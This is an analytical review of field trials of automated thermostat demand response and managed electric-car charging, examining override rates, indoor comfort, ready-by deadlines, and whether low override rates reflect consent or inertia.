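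The simplest analysis compares all the invited homes, including those that ignored the invitation, with all the uninvited ones. This comparison is fair because the invitations are random, but it understates the feature's effect in homes that use it. To correct this, analysts divide the difference by the share of invited homes that took up the feature. During one three-hour event in 2019, about 45% of the invited thermostats ran the demand response feature, so the effect per participating home was about 2.2 times the average over all invited homes. The corrected figure applies only to people who accept when invited, and those who would refuse might react differently.

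Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, used the same design in the same rollout. They studied the eco+ feature that responds to time-of-use tariffs, under which electricity costs more at busy hours. They ran their own lottery among 3,945 Ontario thermostats whose owners had agreed to share data with researchers, and ecobee sent the invitations on 6 August 2019. Their study and the pilot therefore tested the same product, and their samples may overlap.

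The Ontario study is stronger evidence on the time-of-use feature than the pilot. Too few of the homes invited to the pilot switched the feature on, so Demand Side Analytics dropped the random comparison and matched users with similar non-users. The pilot's results may therefore partly reflect differences between homes that chose to use the feature and homes that didn't.

### How much warmer the Ontario homes felt

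Electricity in Ontario cost the most from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. on summer weekdays. The feature could cool the house a little beforehand and then raise the setpoint by 1 to 4°F. Households controlled the size of the adjustment with a slider from 1 to 5, where 4 was the default and 1 turned the feature off. Because the slider limited changes to the setpoint rather than the indoor temperature itself, it remained unclear how the adjustment felt to occupants.

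Blonz and colleagues analysed 2,133 homes with motion sensors, of which ecobee had invited 1,319. About 80% of the invited households enrolled in eco+, but to use the time-of-use feature they also had to enter the name of their electricity supplier and their type of tariff. Many people stopped at the screens for entering these details, and the feature ran in only 367 homes.

Across all the invited homes, the average setpoint in the expensive hours rose by 0.4°F. The share using the feature averaged 24%, because some homes took weeks to start, and dividing by that share gives a rise of 1.68°F (0.9°C) per user. The air conditioner ran about seven minutes less in each expensive hour, and the household saved between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day.

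That division is valid only if the invitation changed nothing except the time-of-use feature. But in about 700 homes that never started that feature, the invitation switched on other parts of eco+, such as one that relaxes the temperature when a house seems empty. The results suggest that this mattered little, because those parts can operate at any hour and setpoints did not change measurably outside the expensive period.

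A higher setpoint bothers only people who are at home once the house has warmed up. The researchers therefore measured discomfort as the gap between the indoor temperature and the household's usual July setpoint for that hour and weekday, counting it as zero in hours when no sensor detected movement. By this measure, the feature added about 0.2°F of discomfort in the average expensive hour, partly because houses took around three hours to warm up noticeably.

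The gap grew by about 0.6°F in the third of homes where people were most often in during the day. It did not grow measurably in the other two-thirds, although their air conditioners also ran less. Blonz and colleagues call this a "win-win" for most customers, but concede that the result is partly built into their measure, which ignores empty houses. The homes where the gap grew are likely to include those of retired people, parents of small children and people who are ill.

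The 0.6°F figure is probably an underestimate for a hot afternoon, for two reasons. It is an average over all weekdays from 6 August to the end of September, including cool ones when the air conditioner would hardly have run. The measure also counts a house that is too cool as uncomfortable. Before the experiment the control homes averaged 73.6°F by day against a setpoint of 75.3°F, so in some hours the feature may have let a cool house warm towards its setpoint, which would count as an improvement.

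### How often the Ontario homes overrode

Blonz and colleagues counted an override when someone changed the thermostat by hand between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. to get more cooling. This happened on about 5% of summer days per home, rising to just over 6% when it was hotter than 80°F outside and falling to 2.8% when the temperature stayed below 70°F. Over a summer with 93 warm weekdays, 5% comes to four or five overrides per home. In about 77% of the homes, someone overrode the thermostat at least once.

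The 5% figure shows how often these households turned up the cooling on an ordinary summer afternoon. It is not the share of automated days that people rejected, because it comes from a table of days before the feature started and covers every home, including those that never received an invitation. The researchers estimated what an override did to the temperature setting, but not whether the feature made overrides more common. Comparing invited and uninvited homes after 6 August would help show that.

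They also left out days when the thermostat was already on hold at 10 a.m. A hold overrides eco+, and before the experiment the thermostats were on hold for about a third of daytime hours. The count therefore misses households that fix their temperature all day, which may have refused the automation more firmly than households that cancel it at 4 p.m.

In the hours after an override, homes with the feature had setpoints no higher than those of the control group, so people who overrode the feature got their own temperature back.

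The researchers also took it as a sign of contentment that few people weakened the feature. They followed the sliders of 1,151 enrolled households until January 2020. About 7% moved theirs to 1 after enrolling, and another 100 households had chosen 1 at the start and kept it. Some 72% ended on the setting they began with. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about a third of enrolled homes in the main sample had the time-of-use feature running and no home needed cooling after September, so many of these people had nothing to react to. The 318 who changed their setting are more informative, and 45% of them asked for more automation.

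### When people undo their own schedules

The California experiment shows how often people change a thermostat when nobody else is controlling it. In *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,385 households recruited at places such as malls and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. About half were offered a free smart thermostat by lottery, and installers fitted it successfully in 73% of those homes. The rest kept their old thermostats. The smart thermostat followed a schedule written by the household, who could also change the temperature from a phone.

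Over 18 months, the smart thermostats saved no measurable energy. The results rule out savings of more than about 4% of electricity and 3% of gas. Manufacturers' studies had estimated savings of 10 to 23%.

To find out why, Brandon and colleagues examined 3,967,558 recorded events from 372 of the new thermostats, from July 2012 to January 2013. The households had set sensible schedules, with typical temperatures close to the US Department of Energy's recommended 68°F for heating and 78°F for cooling. The schedules changed the temperature 3.7 times a day on average, and people overrode them 1.7 times a day. Most of these overrides increased energy use by setting a warmer temperature in winter or a cooler one in summer.

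The authors conclude that people's overrides cancelled the savings. Their data support the claim that overrides were frequent and mostly wasteful more strongly than the claim that overrides explain the missing savings. When they split households by how often they overrode, most of the comparisons showed no clear difference in gas use. Only the tenth of homes that overrode most clearly used more gas, about 0.4 therms a day more than they otherwise would have, against a typical use of 1.5 therms. Households were not randomly assigned to override often, so those homes may have held people who felt the cold or were in all day. Some overrides were not signs of dissatisfaction, since a few households scheduled the heating to stay off and turned it on by phone whenever they were coming home.

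These people overrode their own chosen settings nearly twice a day, with no utility involved. This baseline matters when counting broken limits, because an override during a demand response event may be an objection to the event or a change the person would have made anyway.

### Automation against a button on a phone

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, tested how much it matters who has to act. Their partner, a large Canadian utility, ran the experiment from February 2022 to June 2023 with households that had electric baseboard heating, an electric water heater or a fast car charger. A lottery decided which programme each household could join:

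- In the automated programme (177 homes), the utility lowered the thermostats, switched off the water heater and delayed car charging during events.
- In the app-enabled programme (184 homes), households received the same equipment, but had to turn things down themselves from their phones.
- In the manual programme (242 homes), households had only event notices and a display of their electricity use.

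Another 365 homes received no events and served as a comparison. Each event ran from 7 to 10 a.m. or from 5 to 8 p.m., and the utility gave notice 21 hours and 2 hours ahead. Households in all three programmes could earn between C$1 and C$3 for cutting their use by 10 to 50%, and up to C$6 in some evening events.

The researchers also randomised the timing of events separately for each home, so on any given evening some homes had an event and others did not. Each home had about 50 events. The researchers could compare a home's energy use during events with its own use at other times, and estimate an effect for each household as well as an average.

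The automated homes cut their electricity use during events by 26.3%, the app-enabled homes by 4.8% and the manual homes by 5.3%. Remote control without automation made no difference, and neither did doubling the top reward. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the time, effort and attention responding takes.

Households in the automated programme could press one button to withdraw all their devices before an event, or cancel a single device during it. They did so in 4% of device-events, or about twice per device over the 17 months. About 90% of these cancellations were on thermostats.

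The 4% cancellation rate averages over devices whose interruption people feel and devices whose interruption they rarely notice. If thermostats made up half of the devices and nine in ten of the cancellations, their rate would be about 7%, and the rate for everything else would be under 1%. The 4% also covers summer, when turning down a heater makes nobody uncomfortable, so the thermostat rate was presumably higher still on cold mornings.

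Bailey and colleagues measured electricity use but, unlike the Ontario team, did not measure indoor temperature. They can show that few people cancelled, but not how cold the homes became.

| Experiment | Who set the temperature | What counted as an override | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon and colleagues, California, 2012–13 | The household's own schedule | Any temporary change to the schedule, at any hour | 1.7 a day |
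| Blonz and colleagues, Ontario, 2019 | The household's own schedule, raised in some homes by eco+ | A day with a manual change for more cooling, 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. | About 5% of days, in all homes |
| Bailey and colleagues, Canada, 2022–23 | The utility, during events | One device withdrawn from one event | 4% of device-events |

The California figure of 1.7 changes a day and the Ontario figure of 5% of days differ partly because of how each was defined. The California count includes changes made at night or during winter heating, repeated changes on the same day, and changes that saved energy. The device was also new to the California households, while the Ontario households had owned theirs for at least a year.

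### Content, or not bothering to object?

A low override rate may not mean that the automation respected people's limits, though operators like to read it that way. The experiment by Bailey and colleagues gives the best reason for doubt. In the app-enabled programme, most people did not press a few buttons on their phones to earn a dollar or more. Refusing in the automated programme took about the same effort, so if inertia explains why the first group did not respond, it may also explain why the second did not object.

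If people override a thermostat only when the discomfort outweighs the trouble of noticing and acting, the override rate can understate how often they were uncomfortable. Suppose that, of 100 events, 65 pass unnoticed, 30 are mildly unpleasant and 5 are miserable. If overriding is effortless, people will override 35 times. If it takes enough trouble that they put up with mild discomfort, they will override only 5 times, even though their homes are just as cold.

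Phone data suggest that people often paid no attention to events. Automated homes cut their use by about 22% on event days when nobody opened the utility's app, against 25% on days when somebody did, so the saving barely depended on whether anyone opened it. An unopened app does not prove that nobody knew about the event, because people could have read the notice on the phone's screen or turned up a thermostat by hand.

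The inertia objection has good replies, the most important being that failing to act bothers people more when it leaves a room cold than when it loses them a dollar. Cancellations are concentrated on thermostats, which fits this reply, since people notice a cold room sooner than a water heater that is off for three hours. But a thermostat on the wall is also the easiest device to change, which could explain the same pattern.

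Blonz and colleagues reply that people do override sometimes, so the effort can't be prohibitive. In their records from summer 2018, the gap between actual and preferred temperature rose steeply just before an override and shrank afterwards. Their 77% figure shows that most households knew how to override, and in the California data, people changed their thermostats constantly once they could do so easily by phone.

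These replies show that there is a limit to what people will put up with, but they give little indication of how much discomfort people accept before they act. A moderate version of the objection therefore still holds. It weakens the Ontario evidence less than the evidence from the utility's experiment, because the Ontario researchers measured temperature directly. Even if nobody had overridden, they could have reported that the average gap for people at home all day grew by about 0.6°F. Without a temperature record, a 4% cancellation rate could mean that homes stayed comfortable or that people put on a jumper.

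Income may also matter. Among households surveyed at the end of the utility's experiment, those with incomes under C$50,000 had cut their use by about ten percentage points more than those earning over C$150,000, after allowing for programme and appliances. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the value of time, since a few dollars are worth more effort to someone who earns less. But a household that needs the money may also put up with more discomfort to get it. If so, a low override rate would hide the most discomfort in the homes that most need the money.

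### Experiments that could tell them apart

An experiment could test whether people leave the automation running because they are content or because of inertia, by making it easier to override without changing the temperature. The operator would choose half of the automated homes at random and, an hour into each event, message them that the house is 3°F cooler than usual and ask whether to continue or stop. Cancellations should jump if inertia is holding people back, but change little if they are content. Just moving the cancel button to a more convenient place would probably be a weaker test, because in the app-enabled homes, people given remote controls did not respond more than people without them.

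A message can also suggest to people that they are uncomfortable. To allow for that, the operator could send the same question at random times when no event is running. Some people would ask for more heat then too, and only the extra requests during events would count against the automation.

It would also help to vary the size of the adjustment from 0 to 4°F without telling people which they were getting. The 0°F events would show how often people change their thermostats for reasons of their own, which the California data suggest is often. If overrides rose steadily with each extra degree, people would be noticing and acting on fairly small changes. If overrides stayed flat up to 3°F and then rose sharply, people would be overriding only in response to larger changes, and a low override rate would be weak evidence about whether they felt mild discomfort.

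The most direct evidence would come from asking a random sample of homes on the same day whether anyone had been too hot or too cold, and comparing the answers with the thermostat records. None of the three teams did this. The final survey in the utility's experiment asked whether taking part had been worth people's time, and only 75% of the automated group and about 70% of the others answered.

### Who took part

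Random assignment makes the groups in an experiment similar to each other, but it does not make them representative of the public. The utility advertised online and emailed about 306,000 residential customers, and 9,020 households joined the app. The researchers kept only homeowners in or near a large city who had at least one suitable device, and excluded condos and apartments, which left 1,661 households. They offered the automated programme to 423 of these, and 177 ended up in it. Some of the others who were offered it wanted to join, but their wiring did not meet the electrical code or they never booked an installer.

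Refusals at that stage affect the override rate. The share joining was 59% for the manual programme, 48% for the app-enabled one and 42% for the automated one. Installation problems explain part of the gap between the manual programme and the other two, and the difference between those two may be chance. But people who dislike the idea of a utility adjusting their heating are the most likely both to refuse at the start and to override the adjustments if they join.

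The other experiments also restricted who took part. The Ontario households had bought a smart thermostat and agreed to share its data, and the main results cover only the minority who completed the setup screens. In California, households needed to own their home and have central air conditioning, a smartphone and fast internet. Renters and people who find apps difficult are therefore largely missing from this evidence. People who struggle with the app would find overriding hardest, so a low override rate would be least informative in their homes.

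Bailey and colleagues reply that people who accept such an offer are the right ones to study as long as programmes are voluntary. That holds for a utility planning another opt-in programme. Results from these people are a poor guide to programmes that enrol customers automatically, because those include households that would have turned down the offer and others that don't know there is anything to override.

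## Field trials of managed electric-car charging

Broken limits should be easier to count for cars than for thermostats. A driver can enter a target charge and a ready-by time, and the battery reading shows whether the car met them, whereas nobody records the temperature at which a family becomes uncomfortable. A trial could therefore report how many cars missed their targets. Most teams, however, wanted to learn how much load managed charging could move for the grid, and they describe drivers' experience mainly through overrides. One trial did measure compliance directly and found 100% compliance.

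### A perfect score in Washington State

Ramakrishnan, Hagerty and colleagues (2026) report in *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* that 100% of the cars that plugged in with enough time reached their target charge. They work for the Brattle Group, a consultancy, and their client was EnergyHub, which sells the charging software.

EnergyHub ran the trial with 58 drivers in Washington State in spring 2025. For four weeks the software scheduled charging to minimise the bills drivers would have paid under a tariff with lower night-time prices. For the next four it minimised the cost of supplying the power, using prices from Minnesota. A third period without any control served as a comparison. The software also kept groups of cars under power limits, such as 20 kW for four or five cars, as if each group shared a transformer, although the drivers lived in different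 places.

These power limits were not very demanding. A 20 kW limit allows 200 kWh of charging between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., or 40 kWh for each of five cars. That is nearly twice what drivers in a Canadian trial typically drew on days they charged at home.

The perfect score also applies only to cars that had "sufficient time to charge" and, in the fuller version of the claim, stayed plugged in during the period in which the software could schedule them. The first condition is fair, since no software can fully charge a car that arrives an hour before it leaves. The second excludes a kind of failure that managed charging can cause.

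Suppose a driver gets home at 18:00 and needs 28 kWh, which takes four hours at 7 kW. The software has learned that this driver usually leaves at 07:30, so it starts charging at 03:30. The driver leaves at 05:30 to catch a flight, with half the energy needed. An ordinary charger would have finished at 22:00, so the delay caused the whole shortfall. A count that includes only cars still plugged in at the usual departure time would leave out this session.

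EnergyHub recorded each car's battery level, plug-in status and energy delivered for every 15-minute interval, which is enough data for a better measure. For each session, an analyst could calculate how much charge the car would have had when unplugged if charging had started immediately. A car unplugged below both its target and that level was worse off because of the software. This count would not need to exclude sessions too short to reach the target, because those cars would have been just as short of charge on an ordinary charger.

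The conditions could exclude many sessions. In an Australian trial by the energy company AGL (2023), 32% of plug-in sessions lasted three hours or less. Some of those cars needed only a little charge, and Washington drivers may behave differently. But delays do the most harm in short sessions, and the perfect score provides little evidence about them.

### What 58 cars can rule out

Even without the conditions, a perfect record in a small trial doesn't rule out a fair number of failures in wider use. If each car has a 1% chance of missing its target at some point in the trial, there is a 56% chance that none of 58 cars will miss. If each car's chance is 5%, there is still about a 5% chance that none will.

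Under the rule of three, when n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For small p the solution is close to 3/n. Here 3/58 is 5.2%, so the trial does not rule out a failure rate of one driver in twenty over two months.

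Ramakrishnan and colleagues word their claim as a percentage of cars, but they may have meant charging sessions. Counting sessions makes the upper limit on missed targets look much lower. If the 58 drivers plugged in 2.5 times a week for eight weeks, they had 1,160 sessions, and the limit is 3/1,160, or about 0.26% of sessions. At that rate, a driver with 130 sessions a year would expect 0.34 misses a year. Counting by car gives the same answer, since a 5.2% risk in eight weeks also comes to about 0.34 misses a year. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from no missed targets to roughly one per driver every three years.

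The rule of three accounts only for chance variation. It assumes that the 58 drivers resemble later users of the software, and that each session or car fails independently of the others. A server fault could make dozens of cars late on the same morning, and eight weeks without such a fault are weak evidence about how often one occurs.

The results also call for caution because EnergyHub staff contributed to the study, and its headline finding, that managed charging could save up to $400 per car a year, helps sell the company's product. But Ramakrishnan and colleagues also published unflattering details, including that data delays and errors, rather than drivers' needs, made some cars charge at expensive hours. The compliance figure is plausible for ordinary nights but least reliable for early departures and short stops.

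### Ready-by times that drivers never enter

Only 14% of the drivers entered a ready-by time in their car manufacturer's app, and those who did rarely updated it. For the rest, the software estimated a departure time from when they had unplugged in the past. Most of the deadlines behind the 100% figure were therefore EnergyHub's estimates, so a car could meet its deadline and still not be ready when its driver needed it.

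Inferring when drivers will leave may nevertheless serve them better than relying on the times they enter in the apps. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that inference avoided a missed charging target in 11% of sessions. In those sessions, an optimiser that obeyed the stated ready-by time would have missed the target because the time was missing or out of date. Software could therefore respect every stated limit and still leave many drivers without enough charge, which a count of strict breaches would not show.

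An operator can use a driver's habits to predict departure without weakening the driver's right to set the deadline. The car should be ready by the predicted or the stated departure time, whichever is earlier. Using a prediction to move the deadline later would overrule the driver.

In a trial in Alberta, drivers who had not scheduled a departure were given a default of 8:30 a.m. on weekdays, according to the online appendix by Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*. The app encouraged them to enter their own time but did not require it, so someone who left for work at 7:15 and ignored the prompt would have had a deadline 75 minutes too late. In Britain, the energy supplier OVO left about 1,000 recruits, roughly one in nine, out of the main groups of its experiment because their ready-by times were missing or too late in the day.

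### Paying British drivers to accept a later car

That British experiment was part of CrowdFlex, a programme led by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's electricity supply and demand. NESO's *CrowdFlex report* (2025) covers the summer trial, which ran from July to September 2025 with 33,060 participants. Of these, 10,591 were customers of OVO and the rest were customers of Ohme, which makes home chargers. NESO called 60 events, each lasting half an hour to two hours. It wanted cars to use more power in 40 of them and less in the other 20.

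OVO's software had four hours' notice of each event and rescheduled charging around it, subject to each driver's ready-by time. Before an event that required cars to draw more power, it often delayed charging so that the battery would not already be full. This can meet the ready-by time but leave a driver who sets off early with less charge, because the car is emptier for part of the evening than it would otherwise have been.

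OVO also tried to move the ready-by time itself. It divided 8,071 drivers at random into three groups, all of which earned up to £3 a week for plugging in often. One group got nothing else. The second also received messages, usually two a week, asking them to set a ready-by time one, two or three hours later. The third received the same messages and earned £1 each time they complied. NESO then measured how often drivers made the requested change:

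| Delay requested | Message and £1 | Message only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 32% | 29% | 14% |
| Two hours | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| Three hours | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| All requests | 27.2% | 23.6% | 12.7% |

The last column shows how often drivers who received no request met the same test. Compared with that rate, the message added about 11 percentage points and the £1 added fewer than 4 more. Drivers therefore changed their ready-by time mainly because OVO asked. They were also less willing to accept a delay than they had predicted in an earlier OVO survey, in which 72.8% said they would accept at least an hour.

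The average ready-by time was between 08:15 and 08:30 in the two groups that received messages, compared with 07:30 to 07:45 in the others. This shift of 45 to 60 minutes is large given that only about a quarter of requests succeeded. Either the people who agreed moved their ready-by times by several hours, or different people agreed in different weeks and kept the later setting.

Changing a ready-by time affects any later count of broken limits, because a car that misses the driver's old deadline can still meet the new one. This is not a problem if the driver's mornings have become more flexible. But if the driver accepted the change for £1 and still leaves at 07:45, the car will sometimes be short of charge and the records will show no breach. NESO could have checked by comparing the new ready-by times with when those drivers actually unplugged.

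### The extra hour bought almost nothing

The later deadlines produced no clear benefit for the grid. In events meant to increase power use, drivers who received only the plug-in payments used 21.1% more than comparable unpaid drivers whose cars OVO also controlled. The increase was also 21.1% for drivers who got the messages as well, and 20.0% for those who also got the extra £1. In events meant to reduce power use, the two groups with messages used 5.6% and 8.4% less than the unpaid drivers, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

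NESO suggests that the shift in ready-by times was too small to matter. Another possible explanation is that the extra morning time fell outside all 40 events that called for more power, none of which started between 05:00 and 11:00. The extra time could have helped in the nine morning events that called for less power, by letting cars finish charging afterwards, and those are the events where the results lean slightly in the expected direction.

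OVO also had little to gain from breaking drivers' limits, because most of those limits were loose. The unpaid drivers whose cars OVO controlled plugged in for about 16 hours per session and took about 22 kWh, which a 7 kW charger delivers in a little over three hours. Some of the 16 hours fell after the ready-by time, but a typical night still left OVO many hours to choose from. This is the best reason to believe that a competent operator rarely needs to break a ready-by time, and that breaches will come on unusual nights.

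Paying drivers to plug in worked much better than paying them to accept later ready-by times. The plug-in payments raised the number of plug-in sessions by 23% to 25% at OVO and by 32% to 37% at Ohme, and gave the operators more power to call on without asking drivers to wait longer for their cars. The group paid for both cost £5,550 more than the group paid only to plug in and delivered slightly less extra energy, at £2.96 per kWh instead of £2.35. In this trial, OVO had no commercial reason to pay drivers for later ready-by times.

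Ohme encouraged its customers to switch on automatic scheduling in July, set a later ready-by time in August, and lower their target charge to what they needed in September. It did not pay them for these changes. More people switched scheduling on, and target charges fell slightly. Ready-by times did not clearly change in August but were later in September, and NESO cannot explain why. The groups already differed before the first message, so these results are weak evidence of the messages' effects.

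*Show Me the Money!*, an experiment by Bailey, Brown, Shaffer and Wolak, found that drivers shifted their charging in response to payments but not messages, and went back to their old times when the payments stopped. A ready-by time may stay changed after payments stop, because it is a setting stored in an app. A driver who is paid to accept a later time, such as 08:30, for a week may forget to change it back, and the operator would then keep the looser limit without paying for it. An operator could prevent this by making each paid change expire after one session.

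NESO's *CrowdFlex* (2025) describes a programme that aimed to give operators more control during events while still meeting drivers' requirements for charge and ready-by times. For the summer trial, NESO lists three outcomes: energy used during events, plug-in frequency and the capacity available to shift. It does not list whether cars were ready on time, even though the trial had hundreds of times as many participants as EnergyHub's trial.

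### A software fault that looked like 725 refusals

In late August 2025, OVO's data showed a jump in recorded opt-outs from the trial. A fault in OVO's system had temporarily removed these customers from the tariff add-on that the trial required, which made them ineligible for the rest of the trial.

The fault affected 725 drivers, or 9% of those in the three paid groups. For the last month, OVO's software did not schedule their cars for events, and they could not earn the payments. NESO found that the affected drivers were spread evenly across the groups and had charged much like everyone else, so the fault probably did not distort the main results.

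The three groups shrank by 1,787 drivers between the start and end of the trial, and the operator's software error was large enough to explain about two-fifths of that loss. Treating every departure as a sign of dissatisfaction would badly distort a study of consent, because it would attribute the operator's error to the drivers. The error also broke the agreement in an unusual way, by stopping drivers who wanted to take part.

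EnergyHub's count of overrides had a similar weakness. Drivers often overrode the software without realising it, because a timer in the car or charger started charging while EnergyHub was trying to delay it.

### Alberta let the transformer give way

*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Alberta that tested whether managed charging could protect a neighbourhood's electrical equipment without leaving drivers short of charge. The researchers worked with the distribution company FortisAlberta and the charging app Optiwatt. They randomly assigned 202 cars to three groups: 70 to managed charging, 70 to a discount for off-peak charging, and 62 to a control group. The trial began in July 2023, and the data run to mid-December.

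Few streets have many electric cars yet, so the researchers created "virtual transformers" and assigned ten cars to each. Every day they gave each transformer a random capacity between 12 and 24 kW and subtracted the power that ten ordinary homes would use. The remaining capacity allowed one to three cars to charge at once. Optiwatt's software then put the cars in sequence so that each would reach its target by its departure time.

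On some days no charging sequence could satisfy every driver within the transformer's capacity, so Optiwatt let the transformer overload. Reddy's simulation did the opposite, protecting the transformer and letting cars leave short of charge. Putting drivers first was easy in the Alberta trial because the transformers were hypothetical. An operator of a real transformer would have to weigh a driver's missing charge against damage to equipment that serves ten homes.

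The software still reduced overloads in the busy hours by about 66% from their earlier level, without increasing them at other times. The off-peak discount reduced busy-hour overloads by a similar amount but more than doubled off-peak overloads, because many cars started charging as soon as the cheap period began.

The trial's energy data provide a rough check on whether managed cars ran short of charge. If the software had often left them without enough, drivers should have charged less at home or more elsewhere. Neither happened to a measurable degree. Home charging rose by 0.2 kWh a day relative to the control group, give or take about 1.3 kWh, where the usual level was roughly 11 kWh a day.

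That rules out large, regular shortfalls but not occasional ones. A car that missed 10 kWh once every hundred days would lower the average by only 0.1 kWh a day, well within the margin. It would probably also make up the missed charge the following night, so the total would not change.

Managed cars did charge slightly more between 7 and 9 a.m. The researchers think the cars may have been warming their batteries before departure. The software may also have left some charging until close to the 8:30 default, in which case drivers who left earlier would have lost some of it. Departure times and battery readings for those mornings would settle the question.

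### What it costs a driver to override

In Alberta, drivers in the managed group could press a "Charge Now" button at any time. They did so in 44 of 5,743 managed sessions, or 0.8%. Bailey and colleagues treat this as evidence that drivers tolerated managed charging well.

Managed drivers earned 3.5 Canadian cents for every kWh they charged at home, but lost that day's reward if they pressed the override button. On a typical charging day of about 22 kWh, they lost roughly 76 cents. Few people who urgently needed their car would leave it empty to avoid that loss, but it could easily deter someone who merely wanted the car ready sooner. Each override is therefore better evidence of a real need, but the low total is weaker evidence that the other drivers were content.

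EnergyHub paid drivers $100 for joining and $10 for each month in which they overrode no more than three sessions. They averaged 2.3 overridden sessions a month. Drivers who had already overridden three sessions had a good reason to put up with a slow charge, because a fourth override would lose them that month's $10. The average also doesn't show how overrides were distributed among drivers. If half of the drivers never overrode, the others averaged 4.6 a month and lost the payment in many months.

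AGL's 2022 trial covered about 200 home chargers and blocked charging during fixed hours, with no ready-by time. At first it blocked four hours on weekday evenings. From June it also blocked four hours in the morning, and from October it blocked nine hours a day, weekends included. Drivers could cancel a block in the app for free, which was their only protection if they needed the car in the evening.

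Overrides averaged one a day under the first schedule, two under the second and six under the third. The last increase came largely at weekends, though overrides rose slightly overall. The highest count was 15, about 10% of the chargers, on the Sunday before Christmas. AGL concluded that nine hours a day was starting to test what drivers would accept. Pre-announced ad hoc blocks of up to five and a half hours on hot days produced no more than one override each.

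AGL describes these rates as very low, but it divided overrides by the number of chargers, and most drivers did not charge every day. Its platform recorded 26,354 plug-in sessions over the year, or about 72 a day. Three overrides a day, the average for the whole trial, is about 4% of sessions, and six a day is about 8%. These percentages understate how often drivers overrode the blocked hours when they could, because they include sessions that finished before those hours began.

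| Trial | What an override cost | Overrides counted | Rough share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State, 2025 | The $10 monthly payment, from the fourth overridden session | 2.3 sessions per driver a month | 12% to 23%, if drivers plugged in 10 to 20 times a month |
| Alberta, 2023 | That day's reward, about C$0.76 | 44 of 5,743 sessions | 0.8% |
| Australia, 2022 | Nothing | 3 a day across about 200 chargers | 4% |

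The price of an override does not explain the order of these rates, since the Washington trial paid drivers to limit overrides and still had the highest rate. Much of the difference may be technical. EnergyHub's figure included sessions in which another timer started the car, while the Alberta figure counted drivers who used a button. The software also delayed different amounts of charging in each trial. An operator with a low rate by its own definition therefore does not necessarily treat drivers better than another operator does.

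*AI in Charge* (Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, 2026) studied one of the world's largest managed charging tariffs, under which software charges cars according to wholesale electricity prices. It found similar plug-in and override behaviour in Britain, the United States, Germany and Spain. This makes national habits a less likely explanation for the gaps in the table, and programme design and operators' counting methods more likely ones.

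### Drivers who leave, and drivers who never join

Drivers in Alberta refused much more often by leaving the programme than by pressing the button. Of the 70 cars in the managed group, 20 had left by the end, compared with 9 in the discount group and 3 in the control group. Nine of the 20 left because Tesla blocked the app's repeated attempts to connect and the owners did not reset their passwords in both systems. According to Bailey and colleagues, the drivers of the other 11 actively withdrew, which is 18% of the 61 cars not removed by the password problem.

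Without the nine owners who did not reset their passwords, the difference between the managed and discount groups is too small to distinguish from chance. But some of those owners may not have bothered because they had little interest in the service. Drivers in the discount group could also switch scheduling off in the app, while managed drivers had to override each session or leave altogether.

*If you build it, they may not come* (Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson, 2026) reports a Californian experiment that gave drivers more freedom. The researchers worked with Peninsula Clean Energy, a public electricity supplier south of San Francisco, and randomly assigned offers to 12,174 households known to own an electric car. Because they did not recruit volunteers, the results show how the whole population of owners responds, including those who would ignore an advertisement for a trial.

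Of the 5,432 households offered managed charging, only 124 joined. Enrollment was 1.0% without a monthly payment, just over 2% at $5 a month, just over 4% at $20, and 4.6% at $40 (about 15% of a typical electricity bill). All the offers also included a chance to win $500.

Another group was invited to let the supplier monitor their charging without controlling it. About 2.1% accepted, roughly twice the share that accepted unpaid managed charging. Reluctance to share data therefore explains only part of the low enrolment, and the gap suggests that some owners object to the control itself. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 49 households accepted monitoring and 21 accepted unpaid managed charging.

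Each time they plugged in at home, enrolled drivers could choose whether the software would manage that session. Its first priority was to have the car ready by the time the driver set. About 20% of enrolled drivers never ran a managed session but still received any monthly payment they had been offered. The rest used management only sporadically. In the sessions it managed, the software almost eliminated charging during the expensive hours between 4 and 9 p.m.

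Under this design, an override rate would be almost meaningless, because a driver who prefers an ordinary charge declines management at the start and has nothing to cancel. The share of sessions in which drivers chose management is more useful, and these drivers often declined it. Yet only five households actively left the managed programme, about 4% of those that joined, compared with 18% in Alberta. The trials differed in many other ways, but people may have less reason to leave when they can refuse each session without penalty.

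This freedom reduces the programme's value to the grid. Burlig and colleagues conclude that monthly payments are a weak tool when customers can bypass management at home, and that stricter conditions would probably lower enrolment further. They note that Metcalfe and colleagues found similarly low enrolment in a very different setting. They raise the alternative of requiring owners to register home chargers and then enrolling them in managed charging by default.

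Enrolling owners by default would bring in the 95% or more who turned down even $40 a month. As with the thermostat experiments, override rates among volunteers are a poor guide to how these owners would react. They would also be the least likely to have set a ready-by time in the app, so their limit would be whatever default time the operator chose.

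## Override rates in thermostat logs and programme evaluations

The record of overrides is much larger for thermostats than for cars. Published rates range from 6% to 35%, but each study uses its own counting method, and none counts breaches of users' limits.

### Published rates

Peak Perks, run by Ontario's Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), is the largest programme with a published override rate. It pays C$75 for joining and raises the setpoint by up to two degrees on a few summer afternoons. *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) gives override rates for 2024 of 14% to 33%, depending on the event. About 139,000 thermostats took part, which means roughly 20,000 to 45,000 overrides in an afternoon. The programme has since grown to about 280,000 thermostats, according to IESO's *2025 Year in Review*.

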